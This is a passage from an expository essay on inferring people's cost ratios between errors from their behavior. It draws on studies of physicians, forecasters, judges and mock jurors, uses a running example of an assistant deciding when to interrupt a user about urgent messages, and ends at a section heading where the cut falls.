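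*A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) used a noisy-choice model instead. Boland and Lehmann showed 58 eye doctors 50 simulated patients with high eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma, and asked how likely they would be to recommend treatment. The doctors answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes," which the analysis reduced to no, unsure and yes. Each doctor's threshold was the five-year risk of glaucoma at which a yes and a no were equally likely. Boland and Lehmann excluded two doctors who treated everyone above a certain pressure. The average threshold among the rest was 23%, equivalent to a cost ratio of about 3.3. The most common thresholds were between 10% and 20%, close to the 15% that experts had suggested and the 10% from a decision analysis.

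Three doctors never recommended treatment, so their choices contained no switch. Boland and Lehmann set these doctors' thresholds halfway between the highest risk among the simulated patients and 100%, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. This raises the average, since every threshold set this way is above 50%. An assistant would face the same problem with a user who had never stopped what she was doing for a message. It could put a lower bound on her threshold but would have to guess how far above that bound it was.

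The risks in this study came from a published calculator, so the doctors never had to state a probability. By contrast, *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* fits thresholds to clinicians' own estimates. Using a calculator makes doctors comparable and spares them from estimating probabilities, which they do badly, but it will make a doctor who overestimates risks look more worried about misses than she is.

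Inverse decision theory got its name from research on cervical screening. In *Inverse decision theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) noted that the costs of medical errors can be very hard to specify, while a widely accepted treatment strategy may already exist. They therefore looked for all the costs that would make the accepted strategy optimal. In an earlier conference paper, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) described the strategy as a Pap smear, then an examination called colposcopy if the smear was positive, then a biopsy, then treatment. Using test accuracies from the literature and from 624 women, they found that skipping the biopsy would be better if treating a healthy woman cost less than 1.4 times as much as the biopsy. Doctors who insist on a biopsy are therefore acting as if needless treatment cost at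 least 1.4 times as much, though the calculation doesn't show that they are right.

A user's choice to gather more evidence reveals something about her costs that her final yes or no doesn't. Opening a preview before deciding whether to stop work, for example, suggests that she found checking worth the trouble. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) presents a method that uses which tests people run and when they stop testing to estimate separate weights for missing each diagnosis, running out of time and the cost of each test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats a simpler case, in which someone only decides when to stop gathering evidence, and estimates a set of possible error costs instead of a single value.

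### Inferring a ratio from forecasts

When someone chooses a quantity, such as how much time to allow for a trip, the assistant can infer her cost ratio from how often she errs in each direction. Suppose the traveler who said that a minute of lateness is 5 times as bad as a minute of earliness is late on 40 of her next 100 trips. She allowed enough time on 60% of trips, so she is planning for the 60th percentile of travel time, which implies a ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. If her ratio were really 5, she should have been late on about 17 trips. Allowing for sampling error, her behavior is consistent with a ratio between about 1 and 2.3, but not with 5.

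Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, developed this idea for economic forecasts. They start with a family of loss functions and ask which member would make a series of forecasts rational. They don't need to observe the forecaster's model, a practical advantage over inverse decision theory, which needs a probability for every decision. An assistant could estimate the traveler's ratio from just the time she allowed for each trip and the time the trip took.

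This inference assumes that she used her information well, which the record can partly check. If she plans for the 60th percentile given everything she knows, she should be late on 40% of trips whatever the conditions she knew about when she left. Suppose a third of the trips were in the rain, and she was late on 60% of those and 30% of the others. She was still late on 40% of trips overall, so the difference doesn't show in the overall ratio of 1.5. But no single ratio can make both rates optimal. Either she doesn't allow enough time for rain, or her ratio is about 0.67 on wet days and 2.3 on dry ones.

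Without such a check, an observer can easily mistake a preference for an error, or the reverse. Economists had often found that survey forecasts were biased and concluded that the forecasters weren't rational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that standard tests were poor at distinguishing irrationality from asymmetric costs. A traveler who arrives early on average would fail a test that assumed symmetric costs, although she may just hate being late.

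Even perfect data can't determine the whole loss function, because many different loss functions lead to the same forecast, as Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) point out in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*. The traveler's 60th percentile is optimal if each minute late is 1.5 times as bad as each minute early. It stays optimal if every minute beyond the first half hour of driving counts double in both directions. If her loss rises with the square of the error, the same 60th percentile implies a different ratio, about 1.9 for travel times that follow a bell curve. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend estimating which quantile or expectile someone reports, and they let it vary with circumstances. Using this method, they found that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth tended to be too extreme when extreme values were coming.

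### What these methods assume

All these methods assume that the person minimizes expected cost, or departs from this in a way the model describes. She doesn't have to calculate anything for the assumption to hold. Jarrett and van der Schaar use their model as a compact description of behavior, and say that real decision makers most likely don't update their beliefs exactly as it describes. But Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not weigh probabilities and costs in this way at all. If they don't, the threshold would still describe what the person does in the situations the assistant has observed, but it might not reflect her costs or carry over to new situations.

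Her costs also have to be stable. If she is on call one week and on deadline the next, a record covering both will mix two thresholds, and the estimate will depend on how many messages arrived each week. The options must differ only in the errors they risk, because otherwise her choice may reflect something else, such as dislike of the sender.

The most demanding assumption is that the observer knows which probabilities a person acted on. In signal detection theory, a person's criterion for responding combines her prior beliefs with her costs, and her responses alone don't separate the two. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes a method that tries to infer beliefs and costs together from continuous actions. Another approach is to ask for the probability before mentioning the costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models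 to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with small language models, then gave them the same evidence along with the costs of each error. The models' probabilities shifted, and the models also chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just given. Inferring costs from those actions and the original probabilities would have given the wrong answer.

The same difficulty arises with the user's messages. Her threshold for stopping work is a message that the assistant scores as 40% likely to be urgent, which implies a cost ratio of 1.5. If she believes that such a message is only 10% likely to be urgent, the same choices fit her stated ratio of 9.

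## When does behavior reflect something other than the cost of errors?

Stopping only at 40% would fit the user's stated ratio of 9 if she took a 40% message for a 10% one. She would then be underestimating the odds of urgency, which are the probability that a message is urgent divided by the probability that it isn't, by a factor of six, since 40% means odds of 2 to 3 and 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

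### Beliefs and costs multiply

Someone with a cost ratio of r stops when she believes the odds have reached 1/r. If her believed odds are always b times the true odds, she stops when the true odds reach 1/(b × r). An observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate will therefore infer a cost ratio of b × r. The observer can learn only this product from her choices, and it is 1.5 in every row below.

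| Believed odds as a multiple of true odds (b) | Her cost ratio (r) | What she believes about a 40% message |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 9 | 10% |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 57% |

Four people with these beliefs and costs would stop for the same messages. The last considers a false alarm worse than a miss, so we can't tell from their choices which error a person minds more. A sixfold error is plausible, since the physicians Sreeramareddy and colleagues surveyed overestimated deaths from tuberculosis treatment about eightfold.

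Laidlaw and Russell avoid the problem by assuming that the person and the algorithm both know the true probabilities. Their models of people who ignore some of the evidence don't cover this user, because those people still choose the best rule available to them, while she could do better by her own standards if she stopped for more messages.

### Any goal can fit any behavior

Mistaken probabilities are one case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a user by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner turns those values into behavior, including all her biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. One such planner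 produces the observed behavior whatever the reward function is. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer can already predict everything she will do.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a user's behavior is not enough to identify what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every explanation has to reproduce her behavior, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behavior. But some absurd explanations are about that short. She might care about nothing and stop at 40% by reflex, or she might value stopping at 40% for its own sake. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behavior unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The explanation that she sensibly tries to avoid errors is therefore about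 as simple as the explanation that she wants errors but acts against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify each bias and its strength.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which he can't infer from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Inverse decision theory assumes that the user would rather be right than wrong, which excludes the absurd explanations, and that she knows the probabilities, which sets b to 1. An observer who doubts the second assumption can replace it, for example by assuming that the probabilities she reports are the ones she acts on, or that some features of a case affect her beliefs but not her costs.

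Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. Her call could mean that she wants to win and is relying on her cards, or that she wants to flatter her opponent by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. Seeing what she does when she knows his hand would help us tell which, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly in that case.

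### Skill at telling cases apart

How often someone acts depends on her skill as well as her costs, so an observer who doesn't have a probability for each case can misjudge those costs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages are urgent, and two users both have a cost ratio of 9. One recognizes urgent messages perfectly and stops for 200. The other can't tell them apart, so every message looks 20% likely to be urgent, and she stops for all 1,000. If her ratio were 1.5, she would stop for none. An observer might mistake her low skill for extreme caution in the first case and indifference to misses in the second.

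Signal detection theory separates a person's skill from their threshold for acting by comparing correct detections with false alarms. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* (Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues, 2012) applied it to emergency physicians at US hospitals without major trauma centers. Under the guidelines, these physicians should transfer patients with moderate or severe injuries to a trauma center. The 168 physicians read 30 cases, half of which met the guidelines for transfer, and wrote what they would do. The median physician failed to transfer, or delayed transferring, 80% of the patients who met the guidelines.

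A regression then estimated the physicians' average perceptual sensitivity, which is how far apart the two groups of patients seemed to them, at 0.77. This is low and means that their decisions only weakly followed the guidelines. Their decision threshold, which is how severe a case had to seem before they transferred the patient, averaged 1.45. A threshold of zero would mean they were equally likely to keep or transfer a patient who didn't need a transfer. So the physicians had trouble telling the two groups apart and also leaned toward keeping patients.

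Converting this threshold into a cost ratio requires knowing how common the physician believes serious injuries are. If both numbers are in standard deviations of a bell curve, a patient at the threshold is about 2.3 times as typical of serious cases as of minor ones. Half the patients in the survey were serious cases, so a physician who knew this would be transferring patients when the probability of serious injury reached 69%, which implies a cost ratio of 0.44. But a physician used to a hospital where only 10% of such patients are serious cases would think she was transferring them at 20%, which implies a ratio of 4. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how the unusual mix of cases affected their results.

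Some of the apparent misses also had little to do with the threshold. In about half of them, the physicians recognized that the patient needed a transfer but ordered scans first, and the study counted the delay as a miss. These physicians may have overvalued the scans without undervaluing the transfer.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied real decisions, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments for US veterans. Chance largely determines which radiologist reads an X-ray, so different radiologists see similar patients. The probability that a patient went home with undiagnosed pneumonia was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their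 cost ratios.

Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist receives a noisy signal of the patient's condition and sets the best diagnostic threshold given her own skill and costs. On average, a missed case was 6.71 times as costly as a false positive, which implies diagnosing pneumonia when its probability is at least 13%. This ratio varied little, from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to thresholds of 15% and 11%. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes. Because misses are costlier, a less skilled radiologist does best to diagnose more patients, and making everyone diagnose at the same rate could do harm.

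Mistaken beliefs could still bias the estimate. The model assumes that radiologists set their thresholds optimally, so if they all overestimated the chance of pneumonia, the estimated cost ratio would be too high.

### Mistakes that no cost ratio can explain

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looks for decisions that would be wrong at any cost ratio. Judges in New York City decide whether to detain defendants before trial, based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court. Releasing someone who then fails to appear is a miss, and detaining someone who would have appeared is a false alarm. A judge with a fixed cost ratio should detain the defendants with the highest risk. If the people she releases from one group fail to appear more often than the people she detains from another group would have, she has ranked the groups wrongly, and no change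 in her cost ratio would justify her decisions.

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court. But New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges put an upper limit on the risk. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. His test allowed each judge's cost ratio to vary with the defendant's combination of race and age, and allowed judges to use any private information from the courtroom. At least 20% of the judges still made systematic prediction mistakes. They responded too little to the difference between the defendants with the lowest and highest risk.

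The test assumes that some characteristics, such as a defendant's history of missing court, affect a judge's beliefs but not her costs. Otherwise, a separate cost ratio for every type of defendant could explain almost any pattern. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* how family circumstances missing from the data could distort the test's results. If married defendants were more likely to miss court, and judges thought detaining them did more harm, a judge who released them might appear to misjudge their risk.

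This test could detect a mistake by the user if she stopped for messages at 20% but left similar ones at 60%. It couldn't detect a uniform sixfold underestimate of the odds, because that leaves the messages in the right order. When the error varies between groups, Rambachan shows that we can infer its relative size from the data. Suppose she stops for texts at 10% and for emails at 40%, and a given error is as bad for her with texts as with emails. Then she underestimates the odds for emails sixfold relative to texts. But she could be right about texts and wrong about emails, or the other way around.

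### Effort, incentives and missing costs

Acting can also have costs that the model leaves out. In the running example, leaving an urgent message costs 10 and an interruption costs 1, so the threshold is 0.10. But those costs apply when the assistant does the interrupting. When the user handles her own messages, she may have to find her phone and read through a long thread. If this raises the cost of stopping to 4, her threshold becomes 0.40, which matches her behavior. Her words and habits then agree, and the assistant should use 0.10 because it can deliver the message at a cost of 1.

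Inattention can have a similar effect. If she notices only four in ten notifications, she will leave most messages even when they are very likely to be urgent. A curve fitted as if she had chosen to leave every unseen message will overestimate her threshold. Effort may also affect skill. Chan and colleagues found that more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, although the reports were shorter.

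Other people's incentives can shift a threshold too. Mohan and colleagues found higher thresholds among physicians whose hospitals had no affiliation with a trauma center, and suggest that these hospitals may discourage transfers to avoid losing revenue. Some physicians also wrote that they resented guidelines or disliked giving up control of their patients. None of these reasons reflects how bad they think it is for a badly injured patient not to be transferred. Similarly, *Man and machine* (2026) points out that judges deciding whether to jail a convict often consider more than the risk of another crime, so a cost ratio based on that risk alone would also reflect their other concerns.

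### What further data would settle it

The most direct check on beliefs is to ask the user how likely each message is to be urgent before she decides what to do with it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected this kind of data from 227 radiologists, who used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The probability at which a radiologist starts to recommend treatment or follow-up gives her cost ratio, even if her probabilities are inaccurate. For messages that the assistant scores at 40%, the user's beliefs explain the gap between her stated and behavioral asymmetries if she says 10%, but not if she also says 40%.

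Even when a user can see the assistant's score, the assistant still needs to ask what probability she would assign. When Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's predictions, the radiologists moved toward them but gave them too little weight. Their diagnoses didn't improve on average, although the AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Similarly, a user who sees "40%" next to a message may still believe the probability is lower.

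The assistant's probabilities may also be wrong, which only outcomes can show. If it scores 20 messages at 40%, about 8 should be urgent. If only 2 are, the user was right to treat them as 10% messages. Twenty outcomes are usually enough to tell a 40% rate from a 10% rate, and a longer record would also show how well her own estimates distinguish urgent messages from the rest. The assistant could then tell her how often the messages she left were urgent. If she responds by stopping at a lower probability, mistaken beliefs were probably part of the cause.

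Changing the stakes can separate a user's costs from her beliefs only if the observer knows the new costs. Doubling the cost of a miss should halve the odds at which she stops, whatever she believes, so it would show only that she responds to costs. Suppose instead that she sorts old messages for pay and loses the same amount for either error. She would switch at a true probability of 50% if her beliefs were accurate, and at 86% if she underestimated the odds sixfold.

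To test for effort, the assistant can deliver some messages itself and ask whether she wanted the interruption. To allow for inattention, it can count only the messages she opened or dismissed. If an incentive affects her behavior, her threshold should change when the incentive starts or stops, for example when her employer drops a rule about response times. Missing costs are the hardest to test for because the observer has to think of them first. Asking her why she left a particular message may be the only way to find them.

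## How far apart are stated and behavioral asymmetries when both are measured?

Measuring the gap directly requires a person's stated asymmetry, her decisions, and the probabilities she had in mind when she made them. Few studies have all three, and most of those that do used mock jurors, who hear or read about a trial and give verdicts that affect nobody. In a criminal trial, the false alarm is a wrongful conviction, and a juror who requires a probability of guilt above 50% to convict treats it as worse than a wrongful acquittal.

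### The standards jurors state and the standards they apply

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, describe an earlier experiment in which Simon played a recorded murder trial to students. Half voted guilty or not guilty, while the others estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime. Simon ranked the estimates and used the share of guilty votes to find the threshold for conviction. If 30% had voted guilty, for example, the threshold would be the lowest estimate among the top 30%. The students' threshold by this method was between 70% and 74%, according to MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*.

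Simon and Mahan later asked other people how likely guilt would have to be before they would convict. The average answer was 89% among students, 89% among judges and 79% among people on jury duty. A threshold of 89% fits someone who considers a wrongful conviction about 8 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while the 72% from the first experiment fits a ratio of about 2.6. So the students in the first experiment seem to have convicted on weaker evidence than the students in the second said they would require.

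The people on jury duty also gave mock verdicts on a recorded murder trial. Of the 32 who estimated the probability of guilt before voting, 12 voted to convict, and those 12 gave an average estimate of 68%. This may not be another gap between stated and behavioral standards, because 29% of all the jurors had stated a standard of 70% or lower, and the 12 could have come from that group. Simon and Mahan report group averages, so we can't tell whether any juror voted to convict below her own stated standard.

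Asking for a probability may also change the decision. Of the jurors who gave a probability first, 38% voted to convict, compared with 51% of those who voted first. Among students, the figures were 9% and 20%. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant, but Simon and Mahan think having to give a number makes people more cautious. An assistant that asks a user for a probability before each decision should therefore also look at the decisions she makes when it doesn't ask.

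*In Search of Reasonable Doubt* (Dane, 1985) collected both statements and mock verdicts from 168 psychology students in 42 juries of four. After reading a trial transcript, each student gave a probability of guilt and a verdict. Dane compared the probability with thresholds from several sources and counted how often each threshold predicted the student's verdict. MacCoun reports the results for three of these thresholds.

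| Source of the threshold | Average threshold | Share of verdicts it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Students' ratings of the four possible outcomes | 52% | 82% |
| The standard students said they required | 66% | 77% |
| Simon's ranking method | 73% | 88% |

Only the last row comes from behavior, and it has an unfair advantage in the matching test because Simon's method uses the verdicts to set the threshold. The first two rows are stated asymmetries, and both are below the threshold that fits the verdicts. These students demanded more evidence than they said they would, which is the reverse of what Simon's figures suggest.

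The outcome ratings matched more verdicts than the stated standards did, even though the average threshold they implied was further from 73%. Answers to a question can evidently be off on average and still rank people fairly well by strictness. However, the ratings implied impossible thresholds, below 0% or above 100%, for 11 students, because these students had rated a wrong verdict as good or a right one as bad.

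MacCoun ran a similar test with 321 mock jurors in a car theft case. The outcome ratings and Simon's method again predicted verdicts better than stated standards did, whichever of three formats jurors used to state them. He suggests that people may have exaggerated their standards to make a good impression. That would fit the high figures Simon and Mahan collected, but not Dane's students, whose stated standards were lower than the one they applied.

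Verdicts can also shift while stated standards stay the same. MacCoun describes an experiment by Kerr and colleagues in which some mock jurors heard a lenient definition of reasonable doubt and others heard no definition. Both groups stated an average standard of 82%, but before deliberating, 60% of those who heard the lenient definition voted to convict, compared with 51% of those who heard none.

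### People who call the two errors equally bad

Blackstone's view that wrongful convictions are much worse than wrongful acquittals is not popular. In national surveys that Garrett conducted with Gregory Mitchell and presents in *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023), most Americans rated the two errors as equally harmful, and a sizable minority rated wrongful acquittals as worse. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that 63% of more than 12,000 people chose "equal". But when a survey makes people pick one error as worse, 75% choose wrongful convictions, according to Bastian's *Aversion to Error*. In a survey by Scurich, summarized in the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015), over a quarter of people changed their minds about which error was worse when it applied to them personally.

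Someone who considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad should convict whenever they think the probability of guilt is above 50%. Mock jurors usually require more. Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, fitted logistic curves to the verdicts and probabilities of guilt given by 399 mock jurors across two experiments. In the first, the threshold for conviction was 69% for a theft and 75% for a theft in which a guard also died. In the second, it ranged from 59% to 80% across six versions of the case. A threshold of 70% to 75% implies that a wrongful conviction is two to three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. By this comparison, people's verdicts are more asymmetric than their stated views, although Teitcher didn't ask her mock jurors how bad they thought each error was.

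Her mock jurors had also read instructions to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks the two errors are equally bad but needs 75% certainty to convict may just be following those instructions. Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, found that people set higher thresholds in legal settings even when the costs of the outcomes were the same as elsewhere. They also found that people's own idea of enough evidence was more lenient than either the criminal standard or the lower civil one. So the threshold in a mock verdict partly reflects a rule about trials, as well as the juror's view of the two errors.

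Teitcher's results give another reason to doubt that verdicts depend only on how bad each kind of error would be. In the first experiment, people expected a prison sentence of about 16 years for manslaughter and 7 for theft. A longer sentence should make a wrongful conviction worse and so raise the threshold for convicting, but the two thresholds, 69% and 75%, did not differ significantly. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, though, because the estimates are imprecise: the 95% range for theft alone runs from 59% to 78%.

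People's stated attitudes predict their verdicts. In one study by Garrett and Mitchell, mock jurors saw the same evidence, and 58% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful convictions. This correlation across people doesn't show that any one person's stated attitude matches their decisions.

It's also unclear whether the attitudes work by changing the threshold. Garrett and Mitchell found that people who reject Blackstone's view are more receptive to the prosecution's evidence. In *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, Mitchell and Garrett (2019) also found that attitudes toward the two errors predicted how people assessed fingerprint evidence. Two jurors with the same 75% threshold for conviction will reach different verdicts if the same fingerprint leaves one 80% sure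 of guilt and the other 65% sure.

In a follow-up with a nationally representative sample, Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues at the Wilson Center for Science and Justice looked at decisions outside the courtroom, again using hypothetical scenarios. Attitudes toward the two errors affected whether people, as eyewitnesses, would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger fiddling with a doorknob at night. The center describes the decision about calling the police as more like instinct. But the consequences also differ, since a needless call usually leads to a brief police visit and not a conviction. An assistant shouldn't assume that what a user says about one kind of false alarm applies to another.

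There is some country-level evidence about real decisions. *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types* reports a strong correlation between people's preferences about the two errors and their countries' incarceration rates, which suggests the attitudes matter outside experiments. But incarceration also depends on crime levels and sentence lengths, so we can't infer from these rates what threshold a country's courts apply or whether it matches what the public says.

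### Physicians' ratings and their treatment choices

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, surveyed 41 people, nearly all of them practicing physicians, about six hypothetical patients. Three might have had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and three had a leukemia that might return. They said whether they would treat each patient and rated how much they would regret each error, using the method of Tsalatsanis and colleagues. The study therefore has both a stated asymmetry and a choice for each patient.

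The physicians' choices changed in the direction that a threshold predicts. The table shows the share who would treat at each ratio of treatment benefit to harm.

| Benefits relative to harms | Embolism | Leukemia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 88% |
| Intermediate | 98% | 66% |
| Low | 39% | 20% |

Djulbegovic and colleagues then tested three ways of calculating the threshold. The first used published data on benefits and harms, and the second used each physician's regret ratings. The third, a "dual-processing" model, adjusted the published-data threshold according to the regret ratings, to represent a mix of deliberate and intuitive thinking. The thresholds based on published data matched 68% of the 246 decisions, those based on regret ratings matched 76%, and those from the dual-processing model matched 85%. The dual-processing model was significantly better than the other two, while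 the advantage of regret ratings over published data was of borderline significance. The study had too few physicians to establish which model was best for each patient.

The published data favored treating all six patients, and the survey included advice based on those data. Many physicians still declined to treat when the benefits were low relative to the harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that the physicians weren't just making arithmetic errors, because they had been given this advice.

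In 59 of the 246 decisions, the physician's choice contradicted her own ratings. The contradictions occurred in both directions. When the benefits of leukemia treatment were high, the counts imply that at least 13 physicians chose treatment although their ratings favored withholding it. When the benefits were low, at least 8 withheld treatment although their ratings favored it. Some of these contradictions may not be real. The leukemia descriptions didn't state the probability of relapse, so a physician could have assumed a different one from the researchers. Most of the physicians had also never treated the disease.

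Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence of the size of the gap, because the physicians decided about each patient at only one probability of embolism, which was always 50%. A physician with the same two thresholds as the assistant's user would favor treatment at 50% under either threshold, so she would count as consistent in the study.

The choices of the eye doctors in Boland and Lehmann's study imply a threshold that was, on average, higher than the one experts had suggested. But the experts' advice isn't a statement of the doctors' own views.

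### How large the gap is and which way it runs

Dividing the larger asymmetry by the smaller makes the gaps easier to compare. For the assistant's user, the stated asymmetry is six times the behavioral one. For Simon's and Mahan's students, it was about three times the behavioral one, but these were different groups. For Dane's students, the behavioral asymmetry was larger, at 1.4 times what their stated standards implied and 2.5 times what their outcome ratings implied.

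Dane's comparison is the cleanest because the same people supplied all the data. The two kinds of statement differ by a factor of 1.8, which is more than the difference between the stated standards and the verdicts. So a good part of any measured gap may depend on which question the researcher asked. The gap also has no consistent direction. Jurors' verdicts imply a lower standard of proof than the 89% that students and judges said they would require, but a higher one than the common view that both errors are equally bad would imply.

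All the comparisons of individuals' statements with their choices used hypothetical cases, so no participant had to live with a wrongful conviction or an untreated patient. Most participants were students or volunteers making a single decision. An assistant that knows a user's stated ratio and has a long record of her real choices would have better evidence about her than these studies provide. Until it has that record, it has no good reason to expect her behavior to be either more or less cautious than her words.

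## Why do people state one asymmetry and act on another?

Suppose the assistant has ruled out explanations unrelated to how bad the user thinks each error is. Her probabilities are accurate, stopping work takes no hidden effort, and she understood the question. She still says a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, but she leaves a message unless it is at least 40% likely to be urgent.

Psychologists and economists have several explanations for this kind of mismatch, but have tested them mostly on opinions, ratings of consumer goods and choices between gambles, and hardly ever on the costs of errors. Applying their results to someone's cost ratio therefore requires extrapolation, sometimes a lot of it.

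### Opinions that follow actions

The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people reduce this discomfort by changing one of the things that clash. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, consider someone who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. If D is the total of her thoughts that clash with what she said, and C is the total of those that fit it, her dissonance depends on

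D / (D + C).

A large payment for saying it gives her a good reason, which adds to C and reduces the dissonance. Her opinion should therefore shift most when the payment was barely enough to persuade her.

Festinger and Carlsmith gave 71 male students at Stanford an hour of deliberately tedious work, filling and emptying a tray of spools and then turning pegs. They offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. An interviewer who didn't know about the payments then asked how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who hadn't told anyone the tasks were fun, −0.05 among those who got $20, and 1.35 among those who got $1.

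The difference between the two payment groups was statistically significant, but each group had only 20 people. Festinger and Carlsmith also dropped seven students from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, some because they refused the job or told the woman the truth. If those students disliked the tasks most, dropping more of them from the $1 group would have exaggerated the effect.

Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had already studied what happens after an ordinary choice, using what became known as the free-choice design. He had 225 female students rate eight products, including a toaster and a desk lamp, on an 8-point scale. Most then chose between two of the products, believing they would keep the one they picked, and rated all eight again. Anything attractive about the product a student gave up clashes with her choice, so she should come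 to like that product less and the one she chose more.

When the two products had started with similar ratings, the difference between their ratings grew by 0.92 points, mostly because the rejected product's rating fell. When the ratings had started further apart, the difference grew by 0.62 points. Students who received a product as a gift, without choosing it, didn't rate it any higher afterwards.

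### What dissonance predicts for a cost ratio

Suppose the user leaves a message unanswered that is 25% likely to be urgent, and a colleague badly needed her. By her stated ratio, she should have stopped for it. She can't take the decision back, but she can decide that late replies aren't so terrible. A ratio of 3 or less would justify her choice. So the theory predicts, by extension, that free choices with real consequences will pull her stated ratio toward the one her behavior implies. If her employer had told her to ignore messages that day, her stated ratio should move less because she would have an excuse.

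A toy model shows how far this drift might go. Suppose that when the assistant asks again, she gives the threshold s that minimizes

50(s − 0.10)² + the total regret of her past choices, judged by s.

The first term is the discomfort of giving up her original view, and the second is the discomfort of having chosen badly. With error costs that add up to 1, the regret of leaving a 25% message is 0.25 − s, so each such message she has left raises s by 0.01. After ten of them, s is 0.20 and her stated ratio is 4. After fifteen, s is 0.25 and her ratio is 3, and both stay there because leaving these messages no longer causes regret. The number 50 is arbitrary and represents how firmly she holds her original view.

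If her answers do drift, an assistant could count the same evidence twice. Suppose it weights her stated and behavioral ratios equally by taking their geometric mean. With her original answer of 9 and her behavioral ratio of 1.5, the result is about 3.7, and it interrupts her at 21%. If it asks again after her answer has drifted to 3, the result is about 2.1, and it waits until 32%. Her habits haven't changed, but they now influence the result through both numbers. A statement made after the behavior isn't independent evidence, so the assistant should at least record when she gave each answer.

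Dissonance also can't have caused this gap, because reducing dissonance closes gaps. If she still says 9 after months of leaving 25% messages, she may well never have noticed the inconsistency, since few people would work out that a ratio of 9 means stopping at 10%. Or she may have excused her choices by deciding that the messages hadn't looked urgent or that the matter is trivial. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) warns that the theory may be impossible to falsify because there are so many ways to reduce dissonance.

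### Learning what you want from what you did

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem explained the same experiments differently. His self-perception theory holds that people often have only a vague idea of what they want, and work it out from their own behavior much as they would for a stranger. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a shampoo. She remembers buying it before, concludes that she must have had a good reason, and buys it again, without feeling any discomfort. The user might similarly recall that she usually leaves messages, and conclude that she can't mind missing them very much.

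This kind of inference can be useful because the user may have left those messages for good reasons that she has since forgotten, and her record is the only trace of them. But she may also have forgotten that her phone was in another room, just as the shopper may have forgotten that she was in a rush or that the shampoo was on sale. Her stated values would then include an accident of circumstance.

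Self-perception and dissonance theories both predict that a user's stated ratio will drift toward her behavior. Self-perception should matter most for a user who has never thought about the two errors, while dissonance arises only in a user whose behavior contradicts a view she already holds.

### Does choosing really change preferences?

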